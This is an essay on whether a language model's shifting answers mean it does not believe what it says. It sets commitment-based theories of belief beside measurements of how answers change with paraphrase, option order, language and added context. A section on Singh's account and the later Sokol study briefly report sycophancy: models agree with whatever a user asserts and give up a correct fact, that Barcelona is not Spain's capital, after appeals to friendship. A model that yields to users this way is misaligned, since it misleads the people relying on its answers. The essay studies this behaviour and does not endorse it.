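# Do changing answers show that a language model does not believe what it says?

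## What would it mean for a language model to believe what it says?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and usually answer questions with plain statements of fact. People tend to describe these answers as beliefs, saying that the model thinks a mushroom is edible or thinks a treaty dates from 1648. Philosophers dispute whether such descriptions are literally true. One argument in their favour draws on a theory of human belief, which holds that believing a claim amounts to being committed to its truth, and that a person takes on this commitment by sincerely asserting the claim. One objection is that a model's replies change rather easily.

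Suppose someone asks a model, "Can a goldfish remember something for months?" and it answers yes. In a fresh conversation, the same person asks, "Does a goldfish's memory stretch to months?" and it answers no, only to a few seconds. The two questions mean the same thing, so it is unclear what the model believes about goldfish.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) documents a similar case. It compared models' answers to ordinary questions with their answers to negated versions of the same questions, which call for a different answer. Depending on the model, the answer changed in only 28.9 to 62.6 per cent of cases. A model that gives the same name when asked who did something and when asked for somebody who didn't appears to have affirmed and denied the same claim. Contradictions are harder to spot in longer replies. To test moral consistency, *Incoherent by Design?* (2026)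 has AI agents and human annotators translate three replies about each scenario into formal logic, then compares the replies pair by pair.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model is built around a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay fixed while the model answers questions. The prompt varies, and it consists of the user's question and any instructions and earlier conversation that come before it. The program splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a score for every token that could come next. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) formalizes a model in this way, as a function that outputs the log probability of the next token.

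Turning scores into a choice takes one more step. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the user or operator can choose. A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all of the probability goes to the top-scoring token, and "temperature 0" in practice means always taking that one. At higher settings the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which is what sampling means. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again, until the reply is complete.

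A network trained only on web text might continue a question with another question, or with an advertisement. Developers therefore train it further, on examples and ratings of good replies, until it reliably answers as a helpful assistant. That assistant is a persona, or character, and a prompt can set a different one, such as a ship's surgeon or a sceptical journalist. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to look up a settled opinion about goldfish and report it. The weights may well hold information about goldfish, and that information affects the scores, but so does everything in the prompt.

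Two answers can therefore differ for two reasons. The program may have drawn differently from the same probabilities, which is called sampling variation, or a different prompt may have changed the probabilities. The second effect is called prompt sensitivity when the change in the prompt does not affect whether the answer is true.

A made-up example shows how easily chance variation can be mistaken for an effect of wording. Suppose the model has a 60 per cent chance of answering yes to the first goldfish question and a 40 per cent chance of answering yes to the second. Someone who asks each question once will get different answers 52 per cent of the time. But someone who asks the first question twice will get different answers 48 per cent of the time, so a single disagreement is almost no evidence that the wording mattered. If the chances are instead 95 and 5 per cent, the two wordings get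 different answers about 90 per cent of the time, while one wording asked twice does so less than 10 per cent of the time. In both cases the model answers yes half the time overall, so the total variance is 0.25 if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The wording accounts for 4 per cent of that variance in the first case and 81 per cent in the second.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) makes the same kind of division, using a measure suited to free text. Its total uncertainty is the sum of "paraphrase uncertainty" and "sampling uncertainty". The paraphrase share indicates how sensitive the model is to phrasing, and it should be small in a well-calibrated model because paraphrases ought to produce similar distributions of answers.

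Measuring the two effects requires asking the model many times. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimates sampling variation from ten runs of a single prompt with different random seeds, and the effect of wording from 30 versions of the prompt at temperature 0. Using temperature 0 removes the sampling noise, but it also makes a fall in the probability of "yes" from 51 to 49 per cent look like a complete reversal. The alternative is to sample each wording many times. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, at least 20 to 30 responses for most combinations of task and prompt.

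The relative size of the two effects also depends on what one measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) attributes about 36 per cent of the variance in output quality on creative tasks to the prompt and about 11 per cent to variation within a single model. For output quantity, the figures are about 4 and 34 per cent. Those tasks have no true answers, so the figures don't carry over to factual questions, but the warning about relying on single samples does. How much answers to factual and moral questions vary has to be measured. The worry about belief mostly concerns prompt sensitivity, because varied answers to one fixed question might simply reflect uncertainty, whereas a harmless rewording gives no reason to change one's mind.

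### Belief, assertion and avowal

To believe a claim *p* is to take it to be true. On the common view, as Porcher (2012) puts it in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, what one believes is also what guides one's thoughts and actions. Kent Bach, in a commentary on Mele's *Real self-deception* (1997), separates believing *p* from merely thinking it. A thought is a momentary event, while a belief is a set of lasting dispositions. Bach names two: the disposition to think *p* when the subject comes up, and the disposition to use *p* in reasoning even when it never comes to mind. For example, someone who believes that Frankfort is the capital of Kentucky will say so if asked. The second disposition explains why someone hunting for lost glasses doesn't look in the refrigerator, even if they never think about refrigerators.

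The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines assertion as the act of claiming that something is the case. Saying the words isn't enough. A person who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not asserted that it is raining, and an actor on stage asserts nothing about the real world. On one influential account, people who assert something represent themselves as believing it. The usual evidence for this is a puzzle that G. E. Moore raised. "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" could easily be true, yet it is absurd to assert it. Another family of accounts, more important for the argument below, ties assertion to commitment.

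Language models handle Moore's sentences rather well. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models three sentences for each of 200 claims: a coherent one, one of Moore's kind and an outright contradiction. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often and the contradictions least, which matches how people rank them. Acceptance of the Moorean sentences rose by 40 points, or 53 with reasoning switched on, when the imaginary speaker was reading the claim aloud from a worksheet instead of asserting it. But when each model played speaker and listener separately, the listener did not interpret sentences in line with what the speaker was willing to say, and the models' written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about the paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement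 on speakers. So a model's knowledge that asserting a claim represents the speaker as believing it does not ensure that the model's own statements express beliefs. Philosophers still dispute whether a model can assert anything at all.

For that reason, a neutral term is useful. A *stated answer* is whatever a model outputs as true in reply to a question, regardless of what produced it. An *avowal* is a sincere first-person statement of what one believes, in the form "*p*" or "I believe that *p*".

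On one common definition of sincerity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Mitchell Green, an assertion is sincere if and only if the speaker believes it. This definition rules out sincerely saying *p* without believing *p*. In a weaker sense, a person speaks sincerely if she isn't trying to mislead anyone and thinks she is saying what she believes, though she could still be wrong about what she believes.

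### Self-deception and the avowal gap

Philosophers have found the most use for the weaker sense in discussing self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes Ellen, a student who says that she is doing well in biology. She never looks at her test results, explaining that she knows she didn't miss anything. She rushes off when her teacher tries to talk to her about her grades. She hasn't opened an email with the subject line "your class performance", and the thought of reading it fills her with dread.

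If we model Ellen's condition on ordinary deception, she is both the deceiver, who believes that she is doing badly, and the victim, who believes that she is doing well. This raises the question of whether one person can believe both at once. The philosopher Robert Audi avoids the problem by saying that Ellen has only the first belief. In his commentary on Mele, the self-deceiver sincerely avows *p*, or is disposed to, but "at some level knows or truly believes not-p". Her sincere avowal is almost a belief, and Audi is tempted to call it a "virtual belief", but it doesn't entail one. We can call the mismatch between what a subject sincerely says and what it otherwise takes to be true an *avowal gap*.

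Georges Rey also worked on self-deception in the 1980s, using a computational theory of the mind. In *Self-Deception and Practical Reasoning*, Audi (1989) credits Rey with reasons for positing a further attitude, weaker than belief, but doubts that the theory needs one. The two philosophers may therefore disagree about which attitude lies behind what a self-deceived person avows.

Not everyone accepts that there is a gap. Mele holds that a typical self-deceiver believes the comfortable falsehood because her wish for it to be true biased how she treated the evidence. A suspicion that things may be going badly would then be enough to explain Ellen's dread, without a hidden belief. Porcher suggests instead that we can't accurately describe people like Ellen as believing either claim. Baghramian and Nicholson point out a difficulty for the gap account in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*. If a person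 honestly affirms *p*, it is hard to say what distinguishes her state from believing *p*. Audi answers that she lacks the other behaviour that goes with believing *p*. For example, a student who really believed that she was doing well would open the email.

That answer works only if there is more to believing than what one sincerely says, and the commitment view casts doubt on this. On that view, believing *p* consists in being committed to the truth of *p* and answerable for it. Ellen seems committed to the claim that she is doing well, since she says it sincerely and will defend it if a friend challenges her. She therefore believes what she says, and her avoidance of the teacher can't show otherwise. We then have to say either that Ellen believes two contradictory things, which is the puzzle Audi set out to avoid, or that her avoidance is no evidence of a belief that she is doing badly,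 which is close to Mele's position. A defender of the commitment view might be happy to accept the second option, but doing so gives up something substantial, the idea, familiar both in and outside philosophy, that people can be sincerely wrong about what they believe.

### The view and the objection

On what we can call the *answer-as-belief view*, a language model believes *p* if and only if it states *p* when asked. The objection to this view is that a model's answer to the same question can change with the wording, the order of the options, the persona and the preceding conversation. According to the objection, nothing determines which of these answers would be the belief, so the answers are not beliefs.

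The view doesn't specify how to read "when asked". If a yes under one wording is enough, the goldfish model believes both that goldfish remember for months and that they don't. If the model has to say yes under every wording, it believes neither. The view could also tie each belief to the occasion of asking, so that the model has one belief in the first conversation and the opposite belief in the second. Defenders of the view have to choose among these readings, and much of the argument depends on whether any of them is defensible.

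This dispute is narrower than the one about whether language models have beliefs at all. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness, for instance, and that models have none, will deny that a model believes anything about goldfish even if it gives the same answer ten thousand times in a row, so changing answers don't matter to their view. The objection from changing answers concerns the link between stating and believing, which could fail even in a subject that has many beliefs. If Audi is right about Ellen, she has a belief about her biology grades that differs from what she tells people.

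## Why might asserting something count as believing it?

Suppose Nadia tells a friend that the last train leaves at 23:40. If it leaves at 23:20, he can fairly blame her. If he asks, "Is that true?", she owes him an answer. She can say that she read the timetable, refer him to the clerk who told her, or take the statement back. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili calls the liability to blame "accountability" and the duty to answer "discursive responsibility". A speaker commits to a claim by doing something that makes them responsible in both ways. A guess makes them less responsible. If Nadia had said "I guess it's 23:40", she could have answered that she didn't know whether it was true. Much earlier, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting something to signing a contract.

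So far this concerns assertion, not belief. If Nadia lies to make her friend miss his train, she takes on the same obligations as an honest speaker, but she doesn't believe what she says. Anyone who explains belief as commitment has to say where the commitment comes from and why a sincere assertion would involve it.

### Where the commitment comes from

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom traces a speaker's commitment to other people. He describes conversation as a game in which every participant keeps score on the others, recording what each is committed to and what each is entitled to say. Nadia's assertion commits her to the 23:40 departure and to whatever follows from it, such as that nobody can leave by train at midnight. It also allows her friend to repeat the claim and leave her to justify it. She is entitled to the claim by default, until somebody challenges her. Marsili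 points out that only an incompatible assertion counts as a challenge for Brandom, so "No, it's 23:20" would count and "How do you know?" would not. Marsili thinks this is too strict.

Brandom's scorekeeping doesn't require an inner act. He prefers the term "doxastic commitments" because "belief" can mean either what a person would acknowledge or everything her claims commit her to. But he does require more than producing the right sounds. A parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things has claimed nothing, since it can't use the claim as a reason for anything else or tell what would count against it.

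Isaac Levi's account of commitment comes from a different tradition, which Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, traces back to Alexander Bain. Bain defined belief as what a person is prepared to act upon, and Peirce turned this definition into the view that belief is a mostly unconscious habit. Engel also finds an active side to belief in Peirce. An inquirer can't choose what the evidence supports, but she can doubt a claim, hold to it firmly or withhold judgement, and to that extent her belief is a commitment.

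In *The Fixation of Belief and Its Undoing* (1991), Levi distinguishes believing something from asserting it. He treats a full belief as an undertaking, and assertions, silent assent and habits of action as performances that may or may not fulfil it. Someone who fully believes the axioms of arithmetic has undertaken to accept every theorem that follows from them, though nobody could do this in practice. Her lapses don't cancel the undertaking, just as forgetting an appointment doesn't cancel the promise to keep it. On this view, asserting *p* is one of many ways to honour a belief in *p*.

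Pamela Hieronymi argues in *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005) that the commitment comes from settling a question, and Singh adopts much of her account in *Belief as Commitment to the Truth*. On this account, once Nadia has settled for herself that the train leaves at 23:40, she believes it without any further step. She is then answerable to any question or criticism that bears on when the train leaves, such as whether she looked at the Sunday timetable by mistake. Nobody else has to be present, and she needn't say anything aloud. The account also explains why she could *say* 23:40 for a reward of fifty pounds but couldn't form the belief for it, since the money has no bearing on when the train leaves.

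Singh accepts this but thinks that it leaves something out. Answerability is a result of being committed, so it can't tell us what a person does that makes her answerable. Singh's proposal is that believing *p* involves an exercise of will. The believer represents *p* as true and, in doing so, subjects that very representation to a standard:

$$\text{the representation of } p \text{ as true is correct} \iff p \text{ is true}$$

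Singh models this on a relationship between people. When Jacky commits herself to Joan, she binds herself to treat Joan in certain ways, and Joan can complain if she doesn't. A person who believes something similarly binds herself to the truth. Singh adds that this relationship is monogamous. A belief is correct only if it is true, so it can't also count as correct because it is useful or pleasant.

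Singh uses this exclusiveness to distinguish belief from acceptance. A lawyer may take a client's innocence for granted in court, reason from it and argue for it with conviction. If the client turns out to be guilty, the lawyer hasn't broken his own standard, because he was aiming for a good defence, but someone who *believed* the client innocent would have got something wrong. Since the lawyer also commits himself to acting and reasoning as if *p* were true, that commitment isn't enough for belief. The lawyer and the believer differ in their standard for taking *p* to be true. The believer's standard is truth, which brings a duty to follow the evidence because people have no other way to keep to it.

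On Singh's view, a person who sincerely asserts *p* expresses the same commitment that she makes in believing it, so she can't sincerely assert *p* without believing it. This gives a neat account of Moore's puzzle. "It is raining" expresses a commitment to its raining, and "I don't believe that it is raining" expresses a lack of that commitment, though it looks like a report about the speaker's mind. The two halves therefore conflict about the weather itself. The commitment view is at its strongest here, because it accounts for the absurdity, the tie to evidence and the contrast with the lawyer. Singh admits that it best fits beliefs that people have at some point avowed, aloud or in their heads. It is less clear how it applies to the belief that one is less than 143 inches tall, which most people have never considered.

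In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran discusses how people know their own beliefs. A person asked whether she believes there will be a third world war usually thinks about armies and alliances, just as she would if asked whether there will be one, rather than looking inward for a belief. Moran, who takes this observation from Gareth Evans, argues that she can answer this way because what she believes is up to her. She makes up her mind by considering the reasons, and her "I believe so" expresses the result. If that is right, questioning people is an excellent way to find out what they believe. But Moran also describes a patient in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced, on good evidence, that she believes someone has betrayed her. When she asks herself whether the person really did betray her, she may find that the answer is no, so she can't avow the belief she attributes to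 herself. Moran therefore allows that people can believe things they wouldn't assert.

The accounts make quite different demands on a speaker.

| Account | What creates the commitment | Inner act? | Social status? | Stable assertion? | Reflective endorsement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandom | Making a claim that others can hold one to | No | Yes | No, but one must defend or withdraw it if challenged | No |
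| Levi | Undertaking to hold *p* and what follows from it | An undertaking, which needn't be a conscious event | No | No, since performances can fall short | No |
| Hieronymi | Settling whether *p* | Only settling the question | No | Not as a separate condition | No, but one must be answerable to reasons |
| Singh | Binding one's representation of *p* to a standard of truth | Yes, an exercise of will | No | No, but one can't be indifferent to evidence | Not as a separate step |
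| Moran, on avowal | Making up one's mind about *p* | Yes | No | Not as a separate condition | Close to it, since one answers by considering reasons |

None of these accounts includes stable assertion in its definition of belief. Still, a commitment that lasted no longer than the sentence expressing it would be odd, and whether it would be a commitment at all is also disputed.

### When people say one thing and do another

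Much of the appeal of tying belief to speech comes from human cases, and Marley-Payne collects several in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. A visitor to a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon sincerely says that it will hold her weight, but trembles all the way across. A white American sincerely says that black people deserve equal treatment, but stands further away from them and rates their job applications lower. Ben hears that roadworks have closed a bridge on his way to work. He tells everybody he'll take the long way round, then sets off the next morning on his usual route.

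*Intellectualism* is the view that these people believe what they say and consciously judge, and that something other than belief produces the rest of their behaviour. This sounds natural for Ben. Any passenger would say "But you know it's closed!", and he would agree and turn round. The bridge visitor would also keep insisting that she was safe, and could explain why.

Marley-Payne objects to the arguments for the view. One, from Tamar Gendler, is that beliefs change when the evidence changes. If the staff said that the glass had cracked, the visitor would stop saying she was safe, but no amount of reassurance stops her trembling. Another, from Stephen Stich, is that beliefs combine freely with one another in inference. Marley-Payne replies that what people say often fails these tests. Sam, a teenager, insists that he'll get a good job without working. He would take it back if his friends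 told him that the job market had changed, but not if his parents did. Someone who can't think of a four-letter word ending in E-N-Y may spell "deny" correctly a moment later, so what a person can say doesn't always combine with the other things she can say.

The states behind unspoken behaviour respond to plans and new information rather more than Gendler and Stich allow. When Ben sets off on his old route, he takes his dry cleaning because the cleaner's is on the way. A detour sign will turn him back, and after a few mornings the habit will fade. So a test for belief strict enough to exclude Ben's habit would also exclude Sam's case and much of what people sincerely say. Marley-Payne concludes that the states behind speech and those behind unspoken behaviour are both beliefs, as long as they are sophisticated enough and guide action.

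Intellectualists might narrow their claim to assertions that people would stand by on reflection. Marley-Payne counters with Malcolm, a businessman whose snap judgements of people are more accurate than his considered ones, and reports some experimental support. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked basketball experts to predict a game, and those who had to analyse their reasons first did worse. Malcolm's case also shows that someone can sincerely assert what they would not endorse on reflection, which matters a great deal for a speaker who produces fluent answers without reflection.

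In a commentary on Marley-Payne's essay, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests a few replies that intellectualists could make, though he rejects intellectualism himself and takes belief to be a broad pattern of speech, action and reaction. Intellectualists could still argue that spoken judgements are *substantially* more responsive to reasons than habits are, even if neither is perfectly so. They could say that their use of "belief" suits the theory of knowledge, which is mostly about claims that people would affirm. They could also argue that it may be easier to change a biased person's behaviour by granting that he believes in equality and then showing him where he falls short. Schwitzgebel thinks that each reply has some merit but none is decisive. Another commenter pointed out that some beliefs may never show up in action. Two people could disagree about whether God is the only real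 cause of events and behave identically except in what they say about it.

The commitment view is a better reply because it doesn't depend on speech being the more intelligent kind of behaviour, so I think Marley-Payne's cases don't count against it.

When Sam ignores his parents, he mishandles a claim that he is answerable for, but he can break a commitment and still have it. By contrast, nobody asks the bridge visitor to justify her trembling. Singh likewise says that stubborn mental states that conflict with a person's commitments aren't beliefs. This reply is weaker for racial bias, because people do hold an employer to account for passing over black applicants, whatever he says about equality.

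Zheng and colleagues use the glass bridge to challenge the claim that sincere assertion requires belief. Their visitor has seen the inspection results and watched others cross safely, but she steps back and still expects the glass to give way. On an account of assertion drawn from Jennifer Lackey's work, a person may assert what it is reasonable for her to believe, as long as she asserts it partly for that reason. The visitor could then properly say, "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is." Singh would have to answer that the visitor does believe it and has misdescribed her fear. That answer is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already think that she can expect to fall and still believe the skywalk is safe.

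### Which accounts could cover a language model?

These accounts of belief are about people, and they assume a speaker who can be sincere, has reasons and lives with the consequences of what she says. To apply them to a language model, we have to ask which of these features they need. The answer-as-belief view also makes two claims, that a model believes whatever it states and that it would state whatever it believes, and the accounts bear on each claim differently.

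Brandom's account is the most promising for the first claim. A stated answer is public, and people already treat a chatbot's answers much as they treat Nadia's. They ask for its reasons, point out contradictions and repeat what it told them. If commitment is a social status, it doesn't matter that the program chose each word from a list of probabilities. A defender still has to show that the model can use its claims as reasons, which the parrot can't do. The model's ability to draw conclusions and reply to objections is at least some evidence that it can. The defender also has to say who bears the blame for a false answer, which is harder. Users can stop trusting a chatbot, which resembles the damage to reputation that Marsili describes, but they will probably complain to the company. Brandom's account doesn't help with the second claim, because a speaker's commitments include consequences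 that she has never thought of and might deny if asked.

Hieronymi's account could support the first claim only if we also assume that the model settles the question in producing an answer. Someone might defend this assumption for a model that writes out considerations on both sides before it answers, but it is much less plausible for a one-word reply drawn at random from nearly equal probabilities. Moran's point needs a similar assumption. A model might well give matching answers to "Is *p* true?" and "Do you believe *p*?", but it could have learned to match them from human text, without making up its mind about anything. Zheng and colleagues found that models seem to apply a remembered rule to Moore's sentences, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

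Levi's account doesn't support equating assertion with belief. If answers are performances, a model could state *p* without having undertaken anything, or could have an undertaking that a particular answer fails to fulfil. Someone who wanted to credit a model with beliefs of this kind would first have to identify the undertaking, and the model's answers would be only evidence about it.

Singh's account seems to rule the view out unless a model has something like a will, and even then the way models are trained raises a difficulty. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that models trained on human ratings tend to agree with whatever position a user expresses, probably because raters preferred agreeable replies. An answer that depends on what pleases the user looks more like the lawyer's acceptance than belief.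 Training may also reward accuracy, but Singh's standard is exclusive, so a mixture of truth and agreeableness wouldn't meet it.

### Belief as a working definition

Machine learning researchers often speak of a model's beliefs without relying on any of these theories. They need something they can measure, and the model's output is the obvious choice. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) wrote that a system "can be said to (appear to) believe" a claim if its answers are consistent with that claim and with its other beliefs. Their system stored each answer from a question-answering model as a sentence, a true-or-false label, and a strength between 0 and 1. For example, an entry might contain the sentence "a poodle is a dog", the label "true", and a strength of 0.9.

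A separate program then revised the entries. Suppose the model answers that a swallow is a bird, with strength 0.9, and that a swallow is a fish, with strength 0.6, while a rule that nothing is both carries a penalty of 1.0. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the penalty is 1.0 for keeping both answers, 0.9 for giving up "bird" and 0.6 for giving up "fish". The program picks the option with the lowest penalty, so it gives up "fish". Kassner and colleagues also fed earlier entries back to the model as reminders. In their example, the model first answers that swallows have gills, then changes its answer when the prompt mentions that swallows are not fish. The beliefs in this design belong to the whole system, and they can contradict the model's first answers.

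Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, relied more directly on the model's raw output. They borrowed a deliberately undemanding notion of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought it made sense to speak of a raccoon's beliefs because doing so helps to predict what the raccoon will do. When they edited a model's weights to correct a mistake, they counted the belief as updated if the output changed, though they acknowledged that this ignores shifts in probability that leave the top answer the same. They also tested whether the outputs behaved like beliefs. Their models, small by today's standards at about 100 million parameters, gave the same answer to paraphrased questions 69.5 per cent of the time on one dataset and 25.8 per cent on another. They granted that one might reasonably set a higher bar for belief, but kept the word because being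 like a belief "comes in degrees".

Following work in linguistics, they also say that a plain declarative sentence, unlike "X might be Y", displays "full commitment" to its truth. This is due to the kind of sentence it is, so it is true even of an actor's lines.

Recent work by Sokol and colleagues also uses "belief" and "commitment" interchangeably, and they say that their argument doesn't require settling whether models have beliefs. They look at whether a model endorses a claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it, where endorsing means only producing output that presents the claim as true. This definition let them test how well models hold on to basic facts under pressure. In some conversations, models correctly denied that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, then accepted the claim after the user appealed to friendship and trust. Levi could describe this as a failure to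 honour an undertaking, and Brandom as a change in the score, but in Sokol and colleagues' sense it is only a change in what the model outputs as true.

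## How much do models' answers change when the question stays the same?

Models' answers changed a great deal in early tests. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, which found that the language models of the time often gave inconsistent answers to paraphrased factual queries from a collection called ParaRel. Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that trivial changes to a prompt's format could move a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. In 2024 Moore and colleagues reworded questions, translated them and changed their format. According to Sokol and colleagues' summary of the results, models were reasonably consistent on simple factual topics but less so on controversial ones. Models seemed less consistent still in opinion surveys. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues,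 2026) cites studies in which survey answers changed with wording and format, and became closer to random when researchers shuffled the options.

Recent models mostly give consistent answers when the prompt is identical. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions about online safety to several models, ten times each, and counted a model as consistent on a question if its replies were more likely than not to support one another. GPT 5.5 met this fairly lenient standard on 97.0 per cent of questions, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4 and Claude 4.7 on 92.2. The failures include plain contradictions. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude 4.7 said in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Since answers vary this much even when the wording stays the same, only variation beyond this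 level can be attributed to a change in wording.

### Paraphrase

Faghih and colleagues tested how models respond to paraphrases of questions that have right answers. They used two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question several times, and the researchers discarded near-copies and any version whose meaning had changed. Human annotators agreed with this filtering on 92 to 98 per cent of about 1,250 pairs. Thirteen models then answered every remaining version with random sampling switched off.

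Rewording the questions had little effect on how many the models got right, but a large effect on which ones. Average accuracy across the paraphrases was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Qwen 3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 16.9 per cent on TruthfulQA with the original wording, and 16.9 per cent again when the researchers used its most common result for each question across all the wordings. The gains and losses cancelled out, but the two sets of results differed on 23 per cent of the questions.

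The table gives the percentage of questions on which at least two wordings led to different grades.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 21 | 15 | 8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35 | 26 | 16 | 12 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 8 | 41 | 48 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 | 32 |

These figures count changes in grade, which are not the same as contradictions. Answers to the factual questions were graded correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model counts as consistent if it names two different wrong people, and as inconsistent if it answers under one wording and declines under another. Llama 3.1 8B looks consistent on SimpleQA because it declined to answer about 95 per cent of the time. The models also answered without sampling, so some of the changes may reflect only slight shifts in probability. Even so, GPT-4.1's grade changed on nearly a third of the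 SimpleQA questions, which is too many to dismiss.

Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, though neither size nor reasoning removed the inconsistency. Faghih and colleagues also had models write their own paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. The main effect on GPT-3.5 was that it declined to answer far less often, which raised correct answers from 9 to 12 per cent and wrong ones from 40 to 68 per cent.

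Some newer models did much better in a medical test. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave models a chest X-ray with accompanying text and asked whether it was normal or abnormal. They worded the request in four ways, modelled on different styles of clinical documentation, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

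$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two wordings give the same answer, and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

In one experiment the prompt also included old reports unrelated to the current X-ray. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964 and GPT-5 scored 0.947, while the weakest model, LLaVA 1.5, scored 0.232. For a model that calls half the X-rays abnormal, those scores mean that it gives the same answer to two wordings about 98, 97 and 62 per cent of the time. A second experiment mismatched the image and the text, or left one of them out. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 0.762 and GPT-5 scored 0.753, slightly below the open model Qwen-2 VL at 0.802, while the weak model Janus-Pro scored 0.046, close to the level expected by chance. Restrepo and colleagues warn against comparing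 the two experiments' scores directly, because the templates and inputs differed. Still, the leading models' near-perfect scores come from one set-up and may not hold in others.

The irrelevant reports tested prompt sensitivity, since an old knee X-ray has no bearing on whether a chest is normal. Adding as many as five of them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in at most 2.8 per cent of cases for GPT-5 and 1.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, but in up to 21 per cent for Janus-Pro.

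Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers can only count how often the verdict changes. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, the newest of them GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose among five verdicts, such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault". Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts. The edits themselves had hardly any effect, because the models' verdicts also varied on 4 to 13 per cent of the posts when nothing was edited.

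Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts. One version called the story's author "the main person", and another kept the first person but dropped the forum's jargon. Although the quarrel was the same, some of the changes in verdict may be reasonable. People tend to flatter themselves when they describe their own quarrels, so a sensible reader might trust a neutral narrator more. The 24.3 per cent is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often wording alone changed the verdict.

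A model can also give the same answer every time it sees one wording of a question and a different answer when it sees another. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of gene statistics and asked each for a ranked list of 20 genes. The lists were almost always identical over ten runs of the same prompt. Riasat then compared the lists from two wordings by dividing the number of genes in both lists by the number in either. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 (17 genes in common), Gemini 3 scored 0.08 (3 genes) and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.00 (all 20).

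Gemini's apparent failure may reflect a real difference between the instructions, since one prompt put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect. Claude's perfect score doesn't show that it had read the table well, because on a related ranking task it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. Repeating a question many times can't reveal either problem, since each model's answers would look consistent to someone who used only one prompt.

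In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern. They gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, totalling 157 items, five times in Chinese and five times in English. The models' profiles were so repeatable that a classifier trained on four runs identified which model had produced a fifth run about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Rewording the instructions preserved much of each profile but shifted parts of it, least for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers used the first wording in April 2026 and the second in late June, so updates to the models may explain some of the shift.

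Translation also changed the profiles. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on purity, loyalty and authority, and lower on fairness, than in English. They also left fewer items unanswered after up to five attempts at each, 9 per cent compared with 17 per cent in English.

### Answer order and format

Multiple-choice questions are an especially clean test, because reordering the options doesn't change which one is true. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from the small model Phi-3-mini. When asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, the model chose option A, "heat". It still chose A when the options were reordered to put "electrical", then "solar", then "light" first. Yet "heat" received 44, 44 and 32 per cent of the probability in those three orders, so the model retained some information about the right answer, but its preference for the first position was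 just strong enough to outweigh it.

This bias is much smaller in more capable models, at least on questions with a definite answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools, then shuffled the five options. For the six larger models, shuffling changed whether the answer was correct on between 0.5 per cent (GPT-5) and 6.2 per cent (QwQ-32B) of questions. For the two small models, it did so on 25 and 30 per cent.

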